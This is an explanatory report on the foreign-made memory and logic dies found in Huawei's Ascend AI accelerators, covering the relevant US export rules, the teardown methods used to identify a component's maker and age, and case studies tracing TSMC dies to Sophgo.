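# Foreign-made memory and logic dies in Huawei's Ascend accelerators: what teardowns show

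## The Ascend chips, their memory and the export rules

The Ascend 910 series is a family of AI accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, from the Chinese company Huawei. The first model came out in 2019, and the 910B and 910C followed. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the chips, contract manufacturers make the processors, and specialised companies make the fast memory that sits beside them. Since 2020 the United States has required a licence to supply Huawei with chips that foreign factories make using American technology, and since the end of 2024 it has restricted sales of this type of memory to all of China. Teardown laboratories, which take products apart to identify the components and their makers, have reported processors from TSMC of Taiwan in the 910B and 910C, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in Ascend packages. Whether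 such a find suggests a breach of the export rules depends on which rule applied to the part when it changed hands.

### What an accelerator package contains

An accelerator is supplied as a package, a finished component that holds several pieces of silicon called dies, each carrying a single circuit. The logic die does the computing. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to it, each made of several memory dies on top of a base die. The interposer, a layer underneath, carries the wiring between logic and memory. The research group Epoch AI attributes the speed of this arrangement to short connections and thousands of parallel data paths, which together carry far more data than ordinary memory can send across a circuit board. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers of newer chips join several on one interposer. Nvidia's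 Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks.

The memory has a capacity, measured in gigabytes (GB), and a bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second. Bandwidth often determines the chip's real speed, because the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a study of matrix multiplication on Ascend hardware, quantifies this limit for the original 910. The chip can perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its memory delivers about 1.2 trillion bytes a second. The ratio is about 213, so memory bandwidth limits any program that performs fewer than about 213 operations for every byte it fetches. The same ratio is about 153 for Nvidia's A100 and about 295 for the later H100.

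Multiplying two large matrices easily meets that threshold, since each number is used in many operations. Generating text for a single user does not, because a language model has to read each of its active weights once to produce the next word, and each 16-bit weight (two bytes) is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. At that ratio, the original 910's memory would allow about 1.2 trillion operations a second, less than half a percent of what the logic die can do.

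Operators recover much of this loss by serving many users together, so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them. But the chip also has to store and read back intermediate results for each conversation, called the key-value cache. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper from Huawei and the company SiliconFlow, that the total cache grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous users. They store the model's numbers in eight bits, partly to reduce memory traffic. Memory capacity is also a constraint, because the model they ran, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 671 GB at eight bits each, before any cache.

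### The 910, the 910B and the 910C

Huawei described the original Ascend 910 in August 2019 at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* recorded a power draw of 350 watts and a total of 1,228 square millimetres of silicon. TSMC made the compute die on its N7+ process, a 7-nanometre-class technology. According to Tom's Hardware, the package holds one compute die of about 456 square millimetres, one die for input and output, four HBM stacks, and two dummy dies that carry no circuit and only keep the layout uniform. TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, gives the memory as 32 GB of HBM2 with a total bandwidth of 1,228 GB per second. That comes to 8 GB and 307 GB per second for each stack. (Tom's Hardware labels the stacks HBM2E, the next and faster version, though it calls the interfaces on the compute die HBM2.)

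The 910B has a new compute die. Tom's Hardware compared photographs of it with the original 910's die, described the new die as massively different, and said it was made by SMIC, a Chinese foundry (a factory that manufactures other companies' designs). Teardown reports of TSMC silicon make that attribution less certain.

Huawei put two compute dies into one package for the 910C. Technical papers often call this chip the "Ascend 910", which can be confused with the 2019 model. Zuo and colleagues use the short name for the processor in CloudMatrix384, a Huawei system of 384 accelerators, while *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) calls that system's processor the 910C. Memory figures also help identify which chip a paper means. *AMLA* (2025) and *SMC-AI* (2026), two studies of software for the "Ascend 910", both describe a package with two dies and 64 GB per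 die. The 2019 chip had one compute die and 32 GB in all.

These descriptions are consistent. Zuo and colleagues report that the two compute dies share eight memory stacks. Each die has 64 GB of memory and 1.6 terabytes (TB) per second of bandwidth, so the package has 128 GB and 3.2 TB per second. If the eight stacks are equal, each holds 16 GB and provides about 400 GB per second.

| | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910C |
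|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 |
| HBM stacks | 4 | 8 |
| Memory capacity | 32 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.23 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| Capacity per stack | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| Bandwidth per stack | 307 GB/s | 400 GB/s |

Most of the gain in bandwidth comes from doubling the number of memory stacks. Each stack is also 1.3 times as fast, which brings the total close to the 3.35 TB per second of Nvidia's H100.

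Computing power grew slightly faster than bandwidth. Throughput and efficiency figures from Zuo and colleagues imply about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the 910C, compared with 512 trillion for the original. The break-even point therefore rose from about 417 operations per byte to about 470. With four memory stacks instead of eight, it would be around 940, and much of the second logic die would be wasted on any task limited by memory bandwidth.

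So Huawei needs a lot of HBM. A full CloudMatrix384 uses 3,072 stacks. Its underlying hardware is the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a set of notes on the chip family, cites Huawei as saying that it launched the SuperPoD in March 2025 and had deployed over 300 by September 2025 and over 1,000 by September 2026. If each had the full 384 accelerators, a thousand systems would contain about three million stacks.

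### The export rules in date order

The Entity List is the US government's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, with effect from 16 May 2019 (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). The bureau would presume that licence applications should be denied. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the listing to 2020, but that is when the bureau widened its effect.

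The 2019 listing covered only goods already subject to US export regulations. These were American goods, and foreign goods that had more than a set share of controlled American content or certain links to controlled American technology. Huawei could still buy a chip from a Taiwanese or Korean factory if it fell outside these categories.

The bureau closed part of the gap by amending the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods that factories abroad make with American technology. Under the amendment, effective 15 May 2020, a foreign-made chip for Huawei needed a licence if the factory used equipment derived from specified US technology or software and Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed the chip (Federal Register, 2020). An Ascend processor made by TSMC met both conditions, but a standard memory chip met only the first, because Samsung or SK Hynix designs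 it and sells it to many customers.

Three months later the bureau dropped the condition about design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), effective 17 August, applies to foreign-made items from such factories "no matter from whose design". A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the item will go into a product that Huawei makes, buys or orders, or that Huawei is a party to the transaction in any role, such as purchaser, intermediate consignee or end user. The same rule has applied to memory and logic since then. The bureau can grant licences, but the presumption of denial applies to everything except items that can support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

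Both of the 2020 rules temporarily exempted goods already in production. Huawei-designed chips whose production began before 15 May, and other chips whose production began before 17 August, could go to Huawei without a licence until 14 September 2020. TechRadar's *Samsung will reportedly stop selling chips to Huawei* relayed South Korean press reports that Samsung and SK Hynix would stop shipping to Huawei on 15 September.

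The United States introduced controls on advanced computing chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, but neither step covered HBM sold as a separate component. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM stacks above a certain performance to the US control list, under entry 3A090.c. The bureau argued that a processor cannot use its full capabilities without memory to match, and that China's own advanced chips depended on imported HBM. The entry also covers stacks made outside the United States, through another version of the foreign direct product rule. The regulation took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. Applications to sell to Chinese-headquartered companies face a presumption of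 denial, while those for foreign-owned operations in China have a presumption of approval.

The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), concerned logic dies. It appeared on 16 January 2025 and set extra checks for foundries and chip-packaging firms. They must presume that an advanced logic chip falls in controlled class 3A090.a unless its designer is approved or authorised, or they can rebut the presumption in one of the ways the rule allows. This matters most when a little-known design firm places an order that may be for someone else.

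The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips fewer ways to rebut that presumption. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this change applies to packaging firms as well as foundries. Most of the regulation deals with other matters, chiefly overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies and chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion. The regulation's summary lists no change to the HBM control.

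### Supplying Huawei and supplying China

The 2020 and 2024 restrictions both now apply to Korean memory makers' sales to Huawei. The 2020 restriction covers chips of every kind, but only when they are for Huawei, while the 2024 restriction covers HBM for any Chinese company, whether or not it has a connection with Huawei. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* therefore lists the 2024 restriction under country-wide controls.

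For more than four years only the Huawei restriction was in force. A manufacturer needed a licence to sell a stack to Huawei, but not to sell the same stack to an unlisted Chinese company for use in that company's ordinary commercial products.

| Destination of foreign-made HBM | Before 17 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 to 30 December 2024 | From 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, directly or through another firm with the seller's knowledge | Generally no licence | Licence, presumption of denial (window until 14 September 2020 for stacks already in production) | Licence, presumption of denial |
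| An unlisted Chinese company, for its own commercial products | Generally no licence | Generally no licence | Licence, presumption of denial |

When a manufacturer sells through an intermediary, such as a distributor or design firm, each company's liability depends on what it knew. US export regulations count reason to know as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid liability simply by not asking. The August 2020 rule also covers transfers inside a country. If a Chinese distributor bought HBM in 2023 and passed it on to Huawei, the distributor needed a licence for that transfer even if the manufacturer had no reason to suspect it.

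### The HBM threshold and packaged memory

Entry 3A090.c applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. This density is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The Bureau of Industry and Security preferred it to a limit on bandwidth alone, which would have let chip designers switch to more, smaller stacks at little extra cost.

The 910C's total bandwidth implies about 400 GB per second for each stack. If each of a stack's 1,024 data connections runs at 3.2 gigabits a second, the exact figure is 409.6, or about 410. Taking 110 square millimetres as a working value for the area:

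410 GB/s ÷ 110 mm² ≈ 3.7 GB/s per mm²

That is nearly twice the threshold. The area is less certain than the speed, but the conclusion does not depend much on it, because a stack this fast would have to cover more than 205 square millimetres to fall below the threshold. The original 910 gives a rough check. Its silicon totalled 1,228 square millimetres, of which the compute die took about 456. Even if the four HBM stacks had filled all the remaining area, with no input-output die or dummy dies, each would have measured no more than 193 square millimetres. The bureau said in December 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

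The area matters more for a second limit in the same rule, 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre. A licence exception lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries send HBM below that limit to packaging sites in China. The chip's designer has to buy the stacks directly, distributors may not take part, and a gap of more than 1 percent between the stacks shipped and those returned in finished chips counts as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve. A 410 GB per second stack qualifies only if it is larger than about 124 square millimetres, so one of 110 square millimetres does not. Huawei could not have used the exception anyway, because it is on the Entity List, which rules out licence exceptions.

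3A090.c covers HBM only as a separate component. It no longer applies once a manufacturer has joined the stacks to a logic die in one package whose main function is processing. The package may still need a licence as a processor under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, depending on its total processing performance and performance density. But a product still counts as HBM if the only logic attached to the memory is a die that serves as its control interface, so adding a simple controller does not exempt a stack from 3A090.c.

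The exclusion allows HBM that would need a licence as loose stacks to enter China without one if it is packaged with a processor below the processor thresholds. The bureau judged that the controls on finished products were enough to deal with this. The exclusion makes no legal difference for Huawei, because the August 2020 rule covers packaged chips as well as bare memory whenever the supplier knows that they will end up in a Huawei product.

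## How a teardown identifies a component's maker and age

A teardown can usually identify the maker of a foreign part in an Ascend package and can often narrow down when it was made, but it cannot identify the buyer because the silicon contains no record of the sale.

*CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for attacks on hardware, describes three depths of analysis. A system-level teardown identifies the components and produces a parts list. A technology analysis measures a die's materials and dimensions to establish how a factory made it. In circuit extraction, analysts strip the die layer by layer, take up to a thousand microscope images of each layer, and reconstruct the circuit. To identify a maker, a laboratory needs a teardown and often a technology analysis, but not circuit extraction.

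### From the sample to the bare die

Much of the work is destructive, so it helps a laboratory to have several samples. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from hardware, reports that analysts often start by destroying one die, cutting through all its layers to see what each is made of and how thick it is.

AI accelerators are harder to buy than phones or laptops because they mostly go to data centres, so a laboratory may depend on a reseller or a customer for its sample. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received a 910C but did not say who supplied it. A single sample may also be incomplete evidence, because if a manufacturer buys memory from two companies for the same model, one package may contain parts from only one of them. *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (Bloomberg Law, 2025)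 reports that TechInsights found components from all three companies in multiple samples of the 910C, but limits the claim to "at least some" of Huawei's leading Ascend processors.

Before opening a package, analysts photograph the marks on the outside, since later steps will destroy them. Micron, an American memory manufacturer, marks most of its components with its logo, the product version, the die revision and a date code giving the year and work week. It also laser-engraves a unique number for tracing the individual part. Such marks identify the company that sold the package and usually show when it was assembled. On an accelerator, they apply only to the finished product and don't identify who made the memory under the lid.

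Outside marks are also easy to forge. In a 2012 investigation, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, ordered electronic parts with rare part numbers, and others with date codes later than the maker's last production run, as confirmed by the makers. A testing laboratory judged all 12 parts that arrived to be suspected counterfeits. Someone had re-marked them with the logos and part numbers of authentic parts, and the sellers had altered date codes to make old components look newer.

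An X-ray image shows the inside of the package without opening it. Silicon is nearly transparent to X-rays and metal is not, so the image mainly shows solder joints and wiring. Analysts can use these to count the dies and memory stacks and to compare the layout with that of a genuine part. Warad, Sangthamma and colleagues at the electronics manufacturer Celestica examined two chips that a broker had supplied in 2008 and found that both were counterfeit. They inspected the outside of the packages, scanned them with X-rays and ultrasound, and opened them to examine the dies.

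X-rays are less useful for telling one HBM maker from another. The industry standard for HBM fixes the position of the contacts under each stack, so stacks from competing companies have the same connection pattern.

Analysts dissolve plastic packages with acid to reach the silicon. Advanced packages may hold several dies under one metal lid, which analysts can mill off, according to Karadağ and colleagues. A mistake with either method can ruin the surface that carries the evidence.

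### Die markings, measurements and reference parts

Chip designers often form letters, codes or a logo in the layers of the die. A counterfeiter who grinds down a package and reprints it leaves these marks untouched, so they are much better evidence than the package label. On memory dies, the marks usually identify the maker, because companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix design and manufacture their own dies.

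Logic dies are harder to trace to a manufacturer than memory dies. A HiSilicon processor can carry HiSilicon's marks whether TSMC or SMIC made it, so the marking identifies the designer but not the foundry. The factory prints the marking from the same set of masks as the rest of the die's pattern, so dies made years apart from the same masks have the same marking. A year in the marking therefore refers to the design, not to when the individual die was made.

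To identify the foundry, the laboratory cuts the die and measures the exposed layers under a scanning electron microscope. Hepp and colleagues explain that the cross-section reveals the materials, the dimensions and the type of manufacturing process. The combination of transistor spacing and the number and thickness of the wiring layers differs between foundries. Karadağ and colleagues add that analysts choose the microscope's detector to suit the layer. One type distinguishes metal from insulation, while another shows the fine surface relief of transistor gates. The best settings vary between microscopes, even for the same layer of the same chip.

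A label such as "7-nanometre" is too coarse to identify a chip's maker, because more than one foundry offers a process under that name. The laboratory has to compare its measurements with those of a chip whose origin it already knows. Hepp and colleagues say that identification requires a database of known technologies. Without a matching entry, analysts may be able to describe a process in detail but not say whose it is. Whole components can also go unidentified. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 BRA-AL00 Smartphone* lists several parts as coming from unknown manufacturers and adds that the firm believes most, if not all, are Chinese brands.

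Photographs of a die cannot replace these measurements. Tom's Hardware attributed the 910B to SMIC based on photographs from a chip enthusiast who posts as Kurnalsalts, which showed that the 910B die has fewer cores than the 910 die. A designer has to rework a layout when moving to another foundry, but may also rework it without changing foundries, so the changes were weak evidence for SMIC.

### Five dates in the life of a component

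A statement that a chip "dates from 2020" can refer to several events, and different evidence applies to each.

| Event | What can date it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the die | Year or revision in the die marking; the earliest product known to contain the die | Production may continue for years |
| Manufacture of the wafer | Electronic identification, usually with the maker's records | Outside marks seldom give this date |
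| Assembly of the package | Date code on the package | Someone may have re-marked it, and the parts inside may be older |
| Purchase of the component | Invoices, shipping documents and sales records | No mark records it |
| Sale of the finished product to the user | Sales records; the product's launch gives the earliest date | The chip may have spent years in storage |

Some logic chips store their wafer data electronically. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that identifies the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. The company writes this number into each chip during initial testing. An outsider who reads it still needs the company's records to date the lot.

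HBM adds another assembly date. Micron sells its HBM2E as finished, tested stacks, which the customer's packaging contractor later joins to the logic die. So an accelerator has an assembly date for each stack and a later one for the whole package, and the stacks may have been stored for any length of time in between.

These dates can still narrow down when a stack arrived, even if no mark records its purchase. The stack must have reached the packaging site after it was made and before the accelerator was assembled. If a stack dates from May 2024 and the package from October 2024, the stack arrived before the United States restricted HBM sales to all of China, though the older restriction on supplying Huawei already applied. If the package dates from March 2025 instead, whether the stack arrived before or after the China-wide restriction began cannot be determined from the marks. In both cases,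 the stack could have passed through several companies on the way.

### The identification register in an HBM stack

HBM also has an electronic record of its origin. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), from the standards body for computer memory, requires each HBM device to contain an 82-bit register named DEVICE_ID. The host can read it but cannot overwrite it. More than half of the bits concern the maker, the date and the individual device:

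| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 | 0001 for Samsung, 0110 for SK Hynix, 1111 for Micron |
| Manufacturing location | 4 | A code that each maker defines for itself |
| Manufacturing year | 8 | Number of years since 2011 |
| Manufacturing week | 8 | Week of the year |
| Serial number | 34 | Unique to each device |

The remaining 24 bits cover technical properties such as memory density, stack height and part number. In a Samsung stack from week 30 of 2022, for instance, the manufacturer field would contain 0001, the year field 00001011 (11 in binary) and the week field 00011110 (30).

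The standard's table of fields does not specify which production step the week refers to, so it could be the week the wafer was made, the stack was assembled or the final test was run. The table also has no field for the customer. But the 34-bit serial number field allows about 17 billion values, enough to tell individual stacks apart. A manufacturer that logs serial numbers when it ships could therefore look up the first buyer, although an outside laboratory could not.

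The details above come from the 2015 edition. JEDEC published a later edition, *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM*, in 2020. A laboratory with an HBM2E stack, the type reported in the 910C, would have to decode the register using the edition that applies to that stack.

Reading the register takes very little time once the right connections are available. Every stack has a serial test port based on a standard called IEEE 1500, which Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, describes as part of HBM from the beginning through HBM3. The procedure in the 2015 edition runs as follows:

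1. Apply power in the prescribed order while holding the stack in reset.
2. Release the reset and wait at least half a millisecond while the stack configures itself.
3. Activate the test port and send the instruction code for DEVICE_ID.
4. Copy the register into the port's output and shift out the 82 bits one at a time.

At the port's maximum speed of 50 MHz, shifting out the data takes less than two microseconds. The host can do this while the memory is in normal use, without disturbing the stored data.

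The hard part is reaching the port, because its contacts are tiny solder bumps on the underside of the stack that connect through the interposer to the logic die. JEDEC assigns control of the port to that die, which in an Ascend package is Huawei's own. Ordinary test equipment cannot directly take over that role. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that HBM has some of the signals of JTAG, the usual test interface for chips, but lacks JTAG's standard access port and the controller behind it.

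The most practical approach is probably to run the accelerator in a suitable server and read the register through the logic die. This requires a working card and either software that exposes the data or enough knowledge of Huawei's firmware to get it another way.

Stacks also have a direct-access port, intended for the memory maker, that bypasses the host. Each maker defines the functions of the port's 60 contacts, so a laboratory would need confidential documentation to use it. The port can be reached from outside the package only if the package designer routed its contacts there, which the standard makes optional. The standard suggests 20 separate contacts for each stack and 18 that up to four stacks can share, for a total of 98 with four stacks. Even with these connections, the host can lock the port until someone cuts the power.

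Otherwise the laboratory could detach a stack and connect to its bumps with a special fixture, though this might destroy the stack. Either way, the memory has to work, so the laboratory would need to read the register before using acid or a milling tool, or keep an intact sample to read.

A full reading of a 910C would give eight manufacturing dates, one for each stack, and the package could not have been assembled before the latest of them. TechInsights' announcement about the 910C does not mention such a reading.

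### The Qingyun L540: a 5-nanometre chip from 2020

Huawei's website described the Kirin 9006C, the processor in its Qingyun L540 laptop, as a 5-nanometre chip, according to TechHQ's *A teardown of the latest laptop shows a chip made in Taiwan*. This led to speculation that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, had made it. A few months earlier, a teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone had revealed a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, and a 5-nanometre chip would have been another large step for the company.

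TechInsights took apart a Huawei laptop for Bloomberg News. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) reported on 5 January that TSMC had made the laptop's processor in 2020, around the time US sanctions ended Huawei's access to the foundry.

In *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, TechInsights attributed the laptop's processor die to TSMC "with high confidence". The package resembled that of the Kirin 9000, an earlier Huawei phone processor made by TSMC, and the packaging date was week 35 of 2020. The die had the same arrangement of wiring layers as the Kirin 9000 and was made with the same class of process.

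The matching wiring and process are the best evidence that TSMC made the chip, because nobody can add them to a die afterwards. The date is independent evidence, because if SMIC had made the chip, it would have had a working 5-nanometre process three years before its 7-nanometre chip appeared in the Mate 60 Pro. A forged date code is also unlikely, since forgers generally want parts to look newer.

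Under the ISO calendar, week 35 of 2020 began on 24 August. Bloomberg's report, reprinted by AJOT as *Huawei teardown shows 5nm chip made in taiwan not china*, also puts assembly and packaging in the third quarter of 2020. The wafer must have been made earlier. The finished chip was more than three years old by the time of the teardown report, so Huawei or someone else had either stored it for much of that time, which is the simpler explanation, or used it in another product first.

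The packaging date also fits the temporary exemption for chips already in production, which ended on 14 September, three weeks after the start of week 35. The chips could therefore have been delivered lawfully, but the exemption depended on when TSMC started the wafers and when Huawei received the chips, which the date code does not show.

### The Mate 60 Pro: a known maker and an unknown route

TechInsights found that all the memory in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale in 2023, came from SK Hynix. The phone had 12 GB of working memory and 512 GB of flash storage. *SK hynix Powers Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (TechInsights, 2023) lists the die codes, H583TD64M and H25FTC0, and the SK Hynix processes used to make them. The flash die has 176 layers of memory cells.

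SK Hynix did not dispute that the parts were its own. TechCentral's *SK Hynix probing use of its chips in new Huawei phone* (2023) reported on 7 September that the company had opened an investigation. SK Hynix said it had sold nothing to Huawei since the US blacklisting, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix Investigates Sanctions-Breaking 'Ghost RAM' In Huawei Phone*. PhoneArena's *Two memory chips from Korea's SK Hynix mysteriously found in Huawei* reports that the company also told CNN it was strictly following the American export restrictions.

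Notebookcheck (2023) suggested that the phone's older types of memory might come from stock that Huawei built up before the restrictions, around the time of its Mate 40 phone.

TechInsights' earlier teardowns offer a partial test of this idea. The firm first found the H583TD64M die in a Lenovo phone from 2021. Huawei could have received the die under the same exemption only if SK Hynix delivered it by mid-September 2020, at least three and a half months before a 2021 phone could have gone on sale. Memory makers deliver parts well before a phone's launch, so the explanation remains possible, but the timing is tight.

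The Mate 60 Pro+, a related model, contained 16 GB of SK Hynix LPDDR5X, according to a TechInsights parts list that Electronics360 published. LPDDR5X is the successor to the LPDDR5 in the Mate 60 Pro, so an argument based on the age of LPDDR5 does not apply to the Pro+ and is harder to extend to Huawei's whole range.

The same records show why the route was difficult to trace. After the Lenovo phone, TechInsights found the die in the Xiaomi 12 Pro in 2022 and in two other Huawei phones, the Mate X3 and the P60 Pro, in the first half of 2023. SK Hynix was evidently supplying it to several phone makers. Huawei could have bought it from a distributor, from another manufacturer with a surplus, or through a company set up for the purpose, and the die would be identical in every case.

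A memory die is harder to trace to its buyer than a custom processor. Huawei designed the Kirin 9006C, so the chip's presence at TSMC already linked the production run to Huawei. A memory die is a standard product, so knowing its maker still leaves many possible buyers. HBM stacks are closer to standard memory than to custom processors in this respect, although far fewer companies buy them than buy phone memory.

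A date code later than September 2020 on the Mate 60 Pro's memory packages would have ruled out stock from before the restrictions, but TechInsights' public text doesn't include a date code.

### What subscribers get and the public does not

TechInsights sells its detailed results, and the public often sees only the conclusions. The August 2025 notice about the 910C states that initial analyses were available to early-access subscribers, but it names no component makers. *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* directs subscribers to log in and other readers to contact the sales team. The public learned the names TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix from the Bloomberg report of 3 October, more than five weeks after the notice.

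The product description for TechInsights' report on another chip, *Samsung Exynos Octa 9820 Application Processor Samsung 8LPP ACMOS Essentials*, gives an idea of what a full report contains. It lists a summary of critical dimensions and folders of images, including package X-rays, photographs of the die at different layers, and electron-microscope cross-sections of the logic and on-chip memory. Another specialist would need these materials to check a claim about which foundry made a chip.

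The public pages on the two earlier Huawei devices leave out most of this. The L540 page reports the packaging week and the match with the Kirin 9000 but gives no measurements. It refers readers to a longer illustrated article that requires free registration. For the Mate 60 Pro, TechInsights published photographs of the memory packages but reserved the images of the die markings for its platform. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro ALN-AL00 Smartphone* refers readers interested in the processor to a separate report on its layout.

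An outsider usually has to trust the laboratory on the number of samples, the legibility of the marks, and how closely the measurements match the reference part. TechInsights' long series of earlier teardowns is a good reason to take its identifications seriously, but few others can repeat them. Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of preparation and imaging equipment for circuit reconstruction in the millions of dollars, and they describe unresolved legal limits on sharing the data. They also tried all 30 sets of tools and data that researchers in their survey had published, and could reproduce the main results with only seven. Identifying a maker is simpler than reconstructing a circuit but uses much of the same equipment.

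Short public statements also make it easy to confuse dates. When TechInsights' findings on the 910C came out, Notebookcheck reported TSMC's response that the die was the same as one TechInsights had "analyzed" in October 2024, not a more recently manufactured one. A summary on the industry forum SemiWiki instead gave October 2024 as the date TSMC manufactured the dies. That would be four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which the same summary dates to September 2020.

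## TSMC-made logic dies in the 910B and 910C

In October 2024, news outlets reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC-made logic die in an Ascend 910B, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Within a week, the die was linked to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip from TSMC. A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in the 910C.

### The October 2024 teardown

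TechInsights bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor for analysis, according to *Surprise*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported on 22 October that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's top accelerators and found a TSMC-made 910B. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources describing an unpublished report, and TechInsights declined to comment.

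TechInsights probably did not confuse the card with the similarly named Atlas 300T. That card carries the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made openly before the 2020 restrictions, so a mix-up would have explained the finding. But TechInsights had already examined a processor from an Atlas 300T for its *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, and the two chips' dies differ in size. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, gives about 665 square millimetres for the 910B, which is 46 percent more than the original.

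heise online suggested three explanations: Huawei had stored TSMC chips since 2020, TSMC was still making chips for Huawei (directly or through other companies), or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's technology more precisely than anyone expected. Copying was conceivable because SMIC had based its 7-nanometre process on an earlier one from TSMC. However, TechInsights had been able to tell the two foundries apart in 2023, when it attributed the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone to SMIC. TSMC has since spoken of the Ascend die as a chip that it manufactured, which leaves little room for the copying theory.

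Old stock was a more serious possibility, since Huawei had kept TSMC chips for years before using them in its Qingyun laptop. Bloomberg could not establish whether Huawei had designed or ordered the 910B before the restrictions. The chip's earliest appearance that Bloomberg cited was in server products in 2022, according to CSET.

TSMC told Bloomberg that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, had contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter on its own initiative, and did not know of any investigation into its conduct. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule change and had "never launched the 910B chip". Huawei had held no launch event for the 910B, but the Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server containing it in August 2023, and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 units that year.

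Accounts differ on what prompted TSMC to contact the department. Bicheno (2024), in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*, relays a Reuters report that TSMC did so after learning of TechInsights' discovery. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* mentions a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Ascend processor. Both accounts could be true if the teardown led TSMC to search its orders. According to the Taipei Times (2025), TSMC's next annual report confirms that the company told Washington and Taipei in October 2024 that a chip it had made for a customer might have gone to a restricted entity.

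US export officials had also met TSMC executives in the middle of that month and discussed whether China could obtain restricted technology through third-party distributors. One of Bloomberg's sources said the TechInsights report did not come up.

### From the die to Sophgo

By 28 October, TSMC had reportedly stopped shipping to Sophgo because the customer had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) attributes this to a Reuters report based on two sources. Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining equipment, and was not on the Entity List at the time.

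TechInsights could identify the foundry from its measurements, but it could not tell from the silicon alone who had ordered the die. TSMC could, because a foundry makes a custom logic die from masks prepared for a particular order. It could compare the die with designs in its own files and look up the customer for the matching one. The public reports do not explain how TSMC made the comparison. They use words such as "matched" and "identical" without specifying whether the whole layout agreed or only its main features.

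| Step in the trail | Evidence needed | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC made the die | Cross-sections of the die and of a known TSMC chip | TechInsights |
| Sophgo ordered the die | Design files and order records | TSMC |
| The dies went from Sophgo to Huawei | Shipping and payment records | Sophgo, Huawei and any firms between them |
| Sophgo ordered on Huawei's behalf | Contracts, messages or the history of the design files | Sophgo and Huawei |

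Sophgo denied any involvement. *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* (Clarke) reported the company's statement soon after the shipments stopped, and *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (Freifeld, 2025) quoted the company as denying "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei".

That is hard to accept if the match was close. The die is the main processor of a Huawei accelerator, so Huawei or its subsidiary HiSilicon almost certainly designed it. Sophgo had to obtain the design before it could order the same chip. A distributor reselling surplus stock might explain how the dies reached Huawei without Sophgo's knowledge, but not how Sophgo got Huawei's design.

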